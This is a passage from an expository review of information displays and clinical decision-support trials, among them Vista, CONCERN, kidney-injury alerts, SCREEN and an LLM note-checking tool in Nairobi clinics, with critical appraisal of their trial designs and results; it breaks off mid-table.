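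Extra data takes time to read, which can harm decisions made under time pressure, though it wouldn't harm those of a perfect user with unlimited time. Horvitz and Barry (2013) calculate the harm from this delay in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a paper written in the 1990s about the engineers at NASA's mission control who watched the Space Shuttle's engines. If an engine seemed to fail during a critical burn, an engineer had to decide quickly whether to stop it. Carrying on could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too early could force it to ditch in the ocean. The existing screens were crowded with pressures, temperatures and voltages.

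Their software, Vista, has access to all the sensor data and a model of how the engines and sensors fail. It works out what an expert would decide from the data on the screen, and what the same expert would decide after reading some further item. It then judges both decisions using all the data:

net value of showing an item = expected result of the decision made with the item, after the time needed to read it − expected result of the decision made without it

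Suppose that a perfect outcome is worth 100 points, stopping the burn safely is worth 40 and losing the engine is worth 0. From the main screen, a failure looks 70% likely, so continuing is worth 30 points on average. That is less than 40, so the engineer stops. But a hidden trend graph shows that the pressure sensor is faulty, and with all the data the chance of engine failure is only 5%, which makes continuing worth 95 points on average. If reading the graph takes ten seconds and each second of delay loses a point, showing it is worth 95 − 10 − 40 = 45 points. If the graph instead confirms the failure, the engineer still stops, but ten seconds later, so showing it is worth −10 points.

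In principle, the software should compare every possible combination of items, but 20 items have more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry therefore suggest shortcuts, such as choosing among ready-made panels or considering one item at a time. Considering items one at a time can go wrong when they are useful only together. In the leaking tank, for example, an operator learns nothing from the inflow or the change in volume without seeing both.

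This approach conflicts with ecological interface design. Vista can calculate the value of a reading only for faults in its model, while Vicente and Rasmussen want to show all the constraints because some faults won't be in anyone's model. Horvitz and Barry reduce the conflict by keeping panels in place and only changing their size, letting engineers call up any data by hand, and, in a newer version, highlighting important readings in colour instead of hiding the rest. Highlighting seems the safer choice where unforeseen faults are the main danger, although it doesn't remove the clutter.

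Vista also listed probable faults and ranked possible actions, so it both displayed data and gave suggestions. A version entered service in 1993. Horvitz and Barry say experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they report no measurements of whether engineers decided faster or better. Their argument relies on the calculation and older laboratory work, such as a 1961 experiment in which people worked faster when irrelevant information was filtered out. They also cite evidence that people can hold only five to nine items in mind at once, and perhaps only two with many distractions.

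### Less data and better answers in intensive care

Experiments in hospitals support the concern about too much data. In 2011, Ahmed and colleagues asked 20 intensive-care doctors questions about patients who were said to be bleeding. Each doctor used the standard electronic record for some patients and a display of selected data, grouped by organ system, for others. The table gives the median results. Workload was measured with a standard questionnaire, on which higher scores mean more effort.

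| | Standard record | Selective display |
|---|---|---|
| Data points per patient | 1,008 | 102 |
| Workload score | 58 | 39 |
| Time for the first patient | 145 s | 93 s |
| Errors per doctor | 2 | 0.5 |

The doctors were faster and made fewer errors with a tenth of the data. But they were looking up facts to answer set questions, and the researchers knew beforehand what kind of patient the questions would be about. The experiment can't show whether doctors with the selective display would notice a rare problem whose only sign was among the 900 data points left out.

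Graphing the data isn't always enough either. In 2005, Law and colleagues showed 40 doctors and nurses from neonatal intensive care about 40 minutes of a baby's readings, either as graphs or as a short text. Experts had written the texts to describe the readings without interpreting them. Staff at every level chose more of the appropriate actions after reading the text, and were no slower overall. The experts had already chosen which changes to mention, and that is much of the work of reading a graph. In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, text written by software of that time did no better than graphs.

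More data helped in the reservoir simulation and hurt in intensive care, probably mainly because of how much work it left to the user. The balances added in DURESS spared people calculations they would otherwise have done in their heads. Most of the extra numbers in the standard hospital record gave staff more to search through. The graphs of the babies' readings contained the relevant changes, but the staff had to find them. The amount of data on a screen is therefore a poor guide to the display's quality unless one also knows how much searching and calculating the user must do.

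Expertise and time matter too. The balances mainly helped people who knew the physics, and a doctor with an hour to spare could use a record that would overwhelm them in an emergency. None of these experiments varied the amount of data, its arrangement and the time available separately, so they can't show how much each contributes.

### Pieces of AI information in sepsis treatment

Machine learning can add new kinds of data to a display, such as what happened to similar patients. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors use such information when treating sepsis in intensive care. The researchers call each piece of AI information that can influence a decision a "reasoning cue". Their software found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and derived eight kinds of cue from them. The researchers combined these cues into seven screens.

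They first followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds. Then 25 doctors in specialist training thought aloud while deciding how to treat four difficult cases based on real patients. They had an AI screen for three of the four cases. The main treatments were fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors) and drugs that remove excess fluid (diuretics).

| Cue | How doctors typically used it |
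|---|---|
| Features the patient shares with similar patients | No influence observed |
| Unusual features | To look again at signs that seemed to conflict |
| Risk score | To confirm a plan, or to try a small treatment first if the risk was moderate |
| Difference in risk between treatments | To choose between plausible plans |
| How often other doctors gave a treatment | For reassurance, or to think again if few had given it |
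| Whether most doctors gave the same treatment | To follow the majority, or to accept that several plans were reasonable |
| Mention of a treatment | To consider an option they might have missed |
| Recommended treatment | To accept, adapt or reject it |

Doctors considered a treatment more often when the screen mentioned it. In the case of a man in his seventies who may have had too much fluid in his body, 12 of the 19 doctors whose screen mentioned diuretics considered giving them, and nine of the 12 did so. Of the six doctors without AI, only one considered them. A screen can therefore influence a decision through the options it lists, even if it doesn't recommend any of them.

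Unusual features had a different effect, and in one case they made doctors bolder with fluids. The screen flagged that a woman in her sixties had a history of heart valve disease, which at first sight called for caution. Four of the five doctors who saw this looked for further signs, decided that the problem had resolved, and felt able to give more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

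The doctors wanted help mainly with choices that guidelines leave open, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatment. They disliked seeing options they considered unrealistic, and some wanted to examine the patient's data themselves before the software pointed anything out. In complex cases they preferred concrete statistics from similar patients, which one doctor called "true data". Such statistics can be misleading because doctors don't give treatments at random. For example, if patients who received diuretics survived more often, that may be because they were less ill to begin with.

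Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether any cue led to better or faster decisions. The cases had no agreed right answer. For example, the doctors who originally treated the man in his seventies continued his vasopressors and gave no fluids, and nobody knows whether diuretics would have been better. Only five or six doctors saw each screen for a given case, so the counts are useful for forming hypotheses but not for ranking the cues. The researchers suggest removing cues from a screen one at a time to find out which help.

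*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined 43 papers on AI tools for health professionals, 29 of them about clinical diagnosis. It identified 15 types of information, including the patient's data, the AI's predictions and explanations, evidence from the medical literature, and facts about the data used to train the AI. It also describes 12 patterns for arranging the information or letting users interact with it. One pattern shows a patient's values next to those of a comparable group, which helps a doctor see whether a value is unusual for that kind of patient.

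Twelve health professionals commented on the patterns, and 14 interface designers used them to sketch screens. The designers found that the patterns helped them consider more alternatives and simplify their designs, but no clinician used the sketches to make decisions. Sheng and colleagues selected patterns whose original designers had given reasons for them, whether or not anyone had shown that the patterns improved decisions. The collection is therefore a good source of designs to test.

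### Evidence for and against each possibility

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, in which the decision-maker names the possibilities worth considering and the software shows the evidence for and against each. He proposed it as a replacement for AI that recommends an answer and justifies it with an explanation. Evaluative AI is close to an information-abundant display, except that the software also classifies each piece of evidence as for or against a possibility.

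One way to do this is to compare how likely each finding is under each possible cause. Suppose the doctor treating the ward patient with falling blood pressure thinks a bleed and sepsis are equally probable. If a falling blood count is six times as likely with a bleed as with sepsis, it favours a bleed. If a fever is a third as likely with a bleed as with sepsis, it favours sepsis. If a fast pulse is equally likely with both, it favours neither. Multiplying the three ratios (6 × 1/3 × 1) gives odds of 2:1 in favour of a bleed. This is valid only if the findings are independent, given the true cause.

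The software might also help by suggesting possible causes, but the diuretics example shows that this would influence the doctor too. If the doctor chooses the causes alone, the screen won't show any the doctor hasn't considered. For instance, the ward patient's signs would also fit a blood clot in the lung, but the doctor would see no evidence about it without asking.

Miller, Le and colleagues tested the approach in 2024 by having people estimate house prices. Participants who saw evidence for and against each price range were more accurate than those who got a recommendation, and followed wrong AI predictions less often. They also relied slightly less on the AI when it was right. The task involved no danger and little time pressure, and there were only a few possible answers, all fixed in advance. A doctor with a deteriorating patient has to think of the possible answers first, and reading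 the evidence on each takes time that a single recommendation would save.

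## Hospital trials of warnings and risk displays

Researchers test warnings and risk displays in hospitals by turning them on for some patients, leaving them off for others, and comparing deaths and other outcomes between the two groups. They need these trials to learn whether a system affects survival, because simulators and written cases can only show whether it helps someone decide.

Trials should assign the system at random, because otherwise the groups can differ from the start. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), a non-randomised Korean study, compared patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of an alert with patients whom they did not. Cardiac arrests were about half as common in the first group. But a patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert, before anyone came, would count in the second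 group, which makes reassessment look better than it is. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised trials of kidney-injury alerts, seven of which reported better outcomes for patients. Three randomised trials had less favourable results, some of which suggested harm.

### Randomising patients, beds, wards or clinicians

Randomising individual patients produces the most similar groups, but the same doctors then treat both groups. Suppose an alert raises the share of patients who get the right tests from 40% to 60%, and doctors carry half of this improvement over to patients without the alert. The trial will then compare 60% with 50%, so the effect will look half as large as it is.

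In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomised patients rather than clinicians because several clinicians treat each hospital patient. A typical patient's alerts went to seven clinicians. If only some of the seven could see warnings, most patients would be partly in both groups. However, randomising clinicians would have stopped doctors from applying what they learned from patients with warnings to patients without them.

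If a trial randomises whole wards, everyone who works on a ward gets the same system. But patients move between wards, and one ward may have sicker patients than another. Patients on the same ward also share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike, and each extra patient adds less information. Statisticians estimate the loss with a simple formula:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of patients on the same ward. With 800 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is about 9, so a trial of 60,000 patients is about as informative as one that randomised 6,700 patients individually.

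Randomising beds gives more and smaller units, but the same nurses look after both kinds of bed and can move a patient from one to the other. Researchers can also randomise whole hospitals. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describe a trial in which four Korean hospitals began without the software and switched to it one after another, in random order. This "stepped-wedge" design eventually gives every hospital the software. However, most of the data without the software come from earlier months than the data with it, so any other change over the year can look like an effect of the software.

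Spillover between groups usually hides an effect. Differences between wards or months can hide one or create one.

### A score based on nurses' records

CONCERN is an early-warning system that estimates a patient's risk largely from how nurses keep records. A worried nurse checks a patient more often than the rules require and writes more notes, and the software learned which of these patterns tend to come before a patient gets worse. Every hour it updates a green, yellow or red icon for the risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours. Nurses, doctors and other prescribers see the icon on their patient list when they log in, and can open a screen with details. The system has no sounds or pop-ups, so it is partly a warning and partly a display. The hospitals kept their existing rules on how to respond to a deteriorating patient.

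*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four American hospitals. The trial ran for a year in each of two hospital groups, between October 2020 and October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published it in April 2025. The table shows the number of hospital stays in which each event was the first serious one. A hazard ratio below 1 means the event happened at a lower rate with CONCERN.

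| First serious event | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unplanned move to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |

NEJM Journal Watch calculates one fewer death for every 250 patients. That is a very large effect for a coloured icon, and several features of the trial make the size of the effect uncertain.

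By chance, 12 of the 21 intensive care units gave usual care and only nine used CONCERN, so more deaths would be expected under usual care even if CONCERN had no effect. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for this, which probably partly explains why the adjusted reduction in deaths is 36% while the raw figures differ by 42%. They also say they allowed for similarities between patients on the same unit. But their confidence interval for deaths is almost exactly as wide as 446 deaths would give if every patient had been independent of the others, so the interval may be too narrow.

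The trial counted a patient who moved unexpectedly to intensive care and died there as a transfer, not as a death. CONCERN led to more transfers, so it may have moved some deaths out of the count. But on the raw figures, the extra transfers amount to about 0.18% of patients and the gap in deaths is 0.40 percentage points, so the extra transfers alone can't explain the whole gap.

A third concern is that the analysis left out patients who received an order not to resuscitate before any serious event. If a red icon prompted some doctors to discuss and write such orders for dying patients, the analysis would exclude those patients from the CONCERN group but keep similar patients in the usual-care group. The published figures don't show whether this happened often enough to matter.

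Rossetti and colleagues think CONCERN helped because doctors learned of nurses' worries sooner and moved patients to intensive care while there was still time to treat them. The increase in transfers fits this explanation, but the trial did not test it. The theory of advice also makes it plausible, because information is most useful to someone who doesn't already have it, and a doctor with a ward full of patients can't see that a nurse has taken one patient's pulse five times since lunch.

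Because CONCERN uses nurses' extra checks, it has less information when a nurse is too busy to make them or has not noticed that anything is wrong. A red icon could also make nurses check a patient more often, and those extra checks could then help to keep the icon red.

### Warnings from a heart tracing

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a different kind of warning in Taiwan, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. The software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and estimated the risk of death. If the risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, the doctor received a warning message along with the AI's report. Hospital patients are sicker than average, so about one in ten exceeded this threshold.

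Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group and 4.3% in the control group had died, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.70 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of nearly a third.

Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk tracings, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). This would be expected if the warnings helped, because doctors received them only for high-risk patients. High-risk patients in the warning group also received more intensive care than those in the control group, so doctors seem to have acted on the warnings.

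The most striking result, the difference in heart disease deaths among high-risk patients, is harder to rely on. In the warning group, 0.2% of these patients died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. If about a tenth of all the patients were at high risk, that means one or two deaths compared with roughly 20. The confidence interval for the hazard ratio is wide, from 0.01 to 0.56. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the warnings reduced deaths. Many of them may also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software.

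### A risk display that made no difference

CoMET is a screen that shows how a patient's estimated risk of deterioration has changed, based on laboratory results, vital signs and continuous heart monitoring. In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) tested it over 10,422 patient visits on an 85-bed ward for heart patients at the University of Virginia.

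Under their plan, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (2021), the scores changed every 15 minutes, and research coordinators joined the ward rounds to bring up the display and answer questions. If a patient's score rose by two or more within three hours, a guideline suggested that the nurse examine the patient and consider telling a doctor, but staff did not have to act. The researchers chose this threshold to avoid alert fatigue, and expected each nurse to see such a rise about once every three shifts.

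The main outcome was the number of hours, out of 504 in 21 days, that a patient spent free of serious events, defined as death, cardiac arrest, emergency surgery, emergency intubation or an emergency move to intensive care. The display made no difference to this outcome. Among patients who had an event, those with the display had more event-free hours, but the difference could be due to chance.

The score did carry information, since patients whose risk spiked stayed in hospital for 6.8 days on average, twice as long as the others. The display may have shown staff little that they didn't already know, or something that they could not or did not use. The trial may also have missed a real benefit.

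The trial randomised groups of about six beds and drew new groups every two months. Staff moved 11% of patients into or out of beds with a display, and Keim-Malpass and colleagues report that sicker patients tended to be moved into beds with one. In the analysis, follow-up of these patients ended when they were moved.

This can hide a benefit. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, and the display reduces the number who have a serious event from 50 to 40. In the group without displays, nurses become worried about ten of the 50 and move them to beds with a display just before they get worse. The analysis stops following these ten before their events, so both groups record 40 events and the display appears to have no effect. The plan had allowed for losing 11% of patients through moves and new draws, but a larger trial only makes up for the smaller numbers, not for losing the sickest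 patients from one group.

This makes the trial weaker evidence against CoMET than a trial of 10,422 visits would normally be, but it doesn't show that the display worked. The moves may also be a sign that staff valued the display, though they could have valued it even if it didn't help.

The choice of outcome may also have hidden a benefit. Keim-Malpass and colleagues counted an emergency move to intensive care as a failure, but CONCERN may have saved lives by causing such moves. In the CONCERN trial, the raw rates of deaths and unplanned transfers combined were 2.1% with the system and 2.3% without it, a much smaller difference than for deaths alone.

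A displayed risk score has done better elsewhere. The plan for the CoMET trial cites a randomised trial of over 3,000 very small newborns, in which showing staff a risk score based on heart rate reduced deaths by 20%. That score mainly detected early signs of sepsis, while patients on a heart ward can deteriorate in many ways. Staff may find a rising score easier to act on when it usually indicates the same problem.

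### Kidney-injury alerts

An acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. It causes no symptoms at first, and doctors often miss it, although a blood test for creatinine, a waste product, reveals it. Alerts seem an obvious remedy, and they don't need machine learning, because a simple rule can detect the rise in creatinine that defines the injury.

Wilson and colleagues tested such an alert on 6,030 patients in six American hospitals from 2018 to 2019. When a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record, a pop-up reported the injury and linked to a set of tests. It did not show what was wrong with that particular patient or recommend a treatment. For patients in the control group, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

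Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury. Clinicians responded only slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with alerts, compared with 34.8% of those without, and urine tests for 17.0%, compared with 14.9%. They recorded the injury in the notes of 70% of patients with alerts, compared with 63% of those without. About 24% of patients in each group saw a kidney specialist.

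The unexpected result came from the two hospitals that did not train doctors.

| Hospitals | Patients | Died with alerts | Died without alerts | Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 765 | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching | 5,265 | about 8% | about 9% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |

The evidence suggests that the alerts did real harm in the non-teaching hospitals. The death rate without alerts in these hospitals was the same as it had been two years before the trial, so the control patients had not simply been lucky. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illness reduced the relative risk of death to 1.58 but did not remove the excess. An independent board checked the data four times during the trial, but it could not have seen the pattern because its analyses did not separate the hospitals.

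There are also reasons for doubt. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients in each group died, so the extra deaths in two hospitals were balanced by fewer deaths in the other four. Dividing a trial with no overall effect into parts can produce such a pattern by chance, although chance would not usually produce a difference as large as the one between the two kinds of hospital.

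Wilson and colleagues tested whether extra fluids, medication, specialist visits, the type of clinician who received the alert or the number of other alerts could explain the deaths, and found no support for any of these explanations. They suggested that alerts might distract staff from more important work or lead them to take unnecessary action for fear of being sued, but the trial offers no evidence for either idea. Its ethics committees had allowed it to go ahead without patients' consent because an alert seemed to carry minimal risk.

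Other research has also found disappointing results overall. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but they were associated with fewer kidney injuries getting worse and with more patients receiving dialysis. The additional dialysis could mean either better care or unnecessary treatment.

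The pop-up may have failed because it didn't tell clinicians what to do. Two later trials help show whether more specific advice works better. In the KAT-AKI trial, the alert went to a doctor and a pharmacist, who reviewed the patient's case and sent individual recommendations to the clinicians in charge. Of 4,003 patients, 19.8% in the group with recommendations died, needed dialysis or got worse, compared with 18.4% in the group without. Patients' outcomes did not improve even though the process of care did: ConsultantLive's *KAT-AKI tailored EHR alerts fail to improve AKI management in hospitalized patients* quotes the lead investigator as saying that clinicians had managed the injuries significantly better in several ways.

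The other trial tested whether acting early could prevent the injury. According to ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial*, researchers at the University of Chicago used a machine-learning score to find patients at risk. In one group, a high score automatically triggered a bedside visit from a kidney specialist, who checked fluids, drug doses and blood flow to the kidneys. The visits did not prevent a rise in creatinine. With only 180 patients, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Koyner, one of the investigators, concluded that researchers still need to find out which medication changes help such patients without causing other harm (Pharmacy Times, 2026).

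### Sepsis screening

The SCREEN trial tested sepsis alerts on wards in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software alerted nurses and doctors when a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. After an alert, the set procedure was for staff to examine the patient and consider blood tests, fluids, antibiotics and a call for more help. Wards switched from silent to visible alerts in nine steps.

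Arabi and colleagues, who ran the trial, reported that screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days by 15% (confidence interval 7% to 23%). But this benefit appears only after statistical adjustment. An appraisal by Critical Care Reviews points out that the raw death rates were almost identical, 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without.

The adjustment is reasonable because the pandemic began during the trial, and most patients with visible alerts arrived later, when wards had more patients with COVID-19 (11.8% compared with 5.2%) and more with weakened immune systems. In effect, the statistical model estimates that about 3.7% of the later patients would have died without the alerts. Any conclusion about whether the alerts saved lives depends on how accurate that estimate is, and nobody can check it directly. The trial also excluded some data because hospitals had turned wards into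 intensive care units.

Staff acted on the alerts. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours when the alert was visible, compared with 6.8% when it was silent. Staff tested 14.2% of patients with visible alerts for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood during sepsis, compared with 10.3% of those with silent alerts. But doctors acknowledged alerts for 12.7% of the control patients, who should not have had visible ones. Some of these patients had probably moved between wards, and their exposure to visible alerts would make the effect look smaller.

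After adjustment, some outcomes were worse with screening. Emergency calls for patients whose heart or breathing had stopped were more common (odds ratio 1.24), as were new kidney dialysis (1.20) and infections with *Clostridioides difficile* (1.30), a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. But fewer patients needed drugs to raise their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics. More treatment or the pandemic might explain some of the harms. The estimate of lives saved depends on the same adjustment, so readers who accept it should take these harms seriously too.

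### Why some warnings helped and others did not

The table compares the systems. "Detected" means that the condition was already present, and "predicted" that it had not yet happened.

| System | What the software did | Who was told | Result for patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Predicted deterioration from nurses' records | Nurses, doctors and other prescribers | Fewer deaths |
| Heart-tracing warnings | Predicted death from an electrocardiogram | Doctors | Fewer deaths |
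| CoMET | Predicted deterioration from monitoring and tests | Nurses and doctors | No difference |
| Kidney pop-ups | Detected kidney injury | Clinicians who could write orders | No difference overall, more deaths in two hospitals |
| KAT-AKI | Detected kidney injury | A doctor and a pharmacist, who advised the clinicians | No difference |
| Chicago kidney score | Predicted kidney injury | A kidney specialist | No difference |
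| SCREEN | Detected danger signs of sepsis | Nurses and doctors | Fewer deaths after adjustment, some signs of harm |

Accuracy poorly explains why some of these trials had better results than others. The kidney pop-ups were almost always right (only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the injury), but they did not help. SCREEN used a crude rule and may have saved lives. Warnings still need some accuracy, because staff can't check everyone and most warnings of a rare event are false even with a good system. But none of these trials compared a more accurate warning with a less accurate one, so they can't show how much a better algorithm would help.

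Who receives the warning might also matter. Wilson and colleagues wondered whether their pop-up should have gone to nurses and pharmacists, and CONCERN's designers stress that the whole team sees the same icon. But nurses also saw CoMET, and the heart-tracing warnings worked even though they went to doctors. No trial randomly assigned who received the warnings, so this explanation is conjecture.

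Many researchers blame failures on the lack of a required response. Kim and colleagues, for instance, describe CoMET as a passive display. But CONCERN was also passive and required nothing new of anyone, so if its result is right, a defined next step can't be essential. The kidney trials come closest to testing this directly. Specific recommendations and automatic specialist visits both gave staff a next step, and neither improved the outcome. However, these trials compared the whole package with usual care, not with the same alert without a next step. They also covered only one condition, and a defined next step might still help with others.

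The remaining explanation is the treatment available after an alert. A kidney alert can help only if clinicians can do something useful in response, and Wilson and colleagues say that no strategy for limiting acute kidney injury has been proven. A patient with a failing heart or an infection may benefit from intensive care, drugs or antibiotics, especially if they start early. This explanation fits the results better than the others do, but it rests on a pattern across seven very different trials. Chance, the choice of hospitals and the ways of counting deaths could produce a similar pattern.

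Trials of warnings of low blood pressure during surgery could help distinguish between these explanations. The anaesthetist is beside the patient and has drugs that raise the pressure within minutes, so there is someone to receive the warning, a next step and a treatment. But shortening the time with low pressure by a few minutes is only an intermediate result, and a trial has to count kidney damage, heart attacks or deaths to show that patients benefit.

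The Korean trial that Kim and colleagues describe may give better evidence on whether more accurate alerts help patients. Its software predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs and replaces the hospitals' older warning scores. The researchers set the threshold in each hospital so that staff would get about as many alerts as before, and the hospitals' emergency teams respond under the same rules. If patients do better, more accurate alerts would be a likely reason. Kim and colleagues also argue that CONCERN was tested largely in the hospitals where it was developed, whereas none of the four Korean hospitals had used the trial's software before. Several of the researchers, including Kim, work for VUNO, which makes the software.

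The trial finished recruiting in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027. Its main outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward, among patients who triggered an alert. This outcome has the opposite problem to CoMET's, because if staff move a patient to intensive care and the heart stops there, the trial doesn't count the arrest, and the software could appear to succeed without saving anyone. The trial also records deaths in hospital, which will be the better test. The trial may also be too small. Kim and colleagues assumed that 6.7% of alerted patients would have an arrest without the software's help, but in the earlier non-randomised study of the software, only 1% to 2% did.

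## Trials of feedback on a person's own work

The warnings in the hospital trials depended on the patient's condition, whereas feedback depends on what the decision-maker has done. There are three main kinds:

- Feedback on the state of a machine shows whether a command took effect. For example, a pilot lowers the landing gear and a light shows that the wheels have locked.
- Feedback on an action as it happens shows how well the person is doing it, while there is still time to correct it. For example, a device tells a rescuer to press harder on a patient's chest.
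- Feedback on past work covers many cases at once. For example, a doctor receives a monthly report on how often patients with simple colds left with antibiotics.

Researchers have run trials of feedback on people's actions and past work, mostly in health care. Evidence on feedback about a machine's state comes mainly from accidents in which an indicator was wrong, because it would be too dangerous to run a trial in which half the pilots had no landing-gear light.

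Feedback lets people make their own judgement first. A clinician who examines a patient and records a diagnosis before seeing the software's answer can use what the patient said and how the patient looked, without the software's influence. The clinician also keeps practising the skill and can learn by comparing the two answers. But feedback may arrive too late to act on easily, and people may defend decisions they have already made, as clinicians in laboratory experiments often did. People might also take less care over their work if they know software will check it.

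### A language model that checks clinicians' notes

AI Consult is a tool that checks clinicians' notes during a patient's visit. Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, developed it for its clinical officers, who have a three-year training in medicine and see most patients without a doctor. The version introduced in January 2025 works in five steps:

1. The clinician fills in part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, and moves to the next field.
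2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, together with a summary of the relevant guidelines and some examples.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.
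5. The clinician changes the record or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check.

The flags are feedback because they respond to what the clinician has written. But a red flag is also a warning, and the text behind it usually contains a suggestion, so trials of AI Consult test all three together.

In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to ask for comments. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had doctors review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for them. The clinicians changed nothing in 62% of these visits. The reviewers had safety concerns about 547 of the original notes, and the advice removed or reduced the risk in 118 cases. They also found potentially harmful advice in 115 cases, and clinicians adopted at least part of it in 67. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a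 result.

Penda considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Checking each field as the clinician leaves it gives feedback while the decision is still easy to change.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had it. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

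| Type of error | First month | Following seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first month's differences in diagnosis and treatment could be due to chance. For the later period, judging by the published figures, reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

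After the first month, engineers had made the software faster and Penda had begun to coach the clinicians who used it. Managers told each clinician how often they left a red flag unresolved and how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red flag then fell to 20% in the group that saw the software's flags, while it stayed at about 40% in the group where the software ran without showing them. The later results therefore measure the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

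Clinicians with the tool also came to trigger fewer red flags. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while the other group's share hardly changed. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, though the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that the software wouldn't flag.

The same doubt applies to the error rates, because the reviewers judged the notes without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The measured benefit was even larger when language models reviewed the notes, and the reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger benefit may be because a language model had also checked the notes during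 the visit. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped to analyse and report it.

Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance, and staff reached fewer than 40% of the patients for this follow-up.

### A trial that followed the patients

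*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a second trial, which ran from April to July 2025 and had patients' recovery as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Six family doctors, who did not know which clinical officers had used the tool, then decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. Treatment failure meant returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

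Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but this difference could be due to chance.

Raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects when the two groups have different mixes of patients. Suppose a trial has only two clinics, and clinic B's patients are much sicker.

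| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 3,200 (1.0%) | 6 of 800 (0.75%) |
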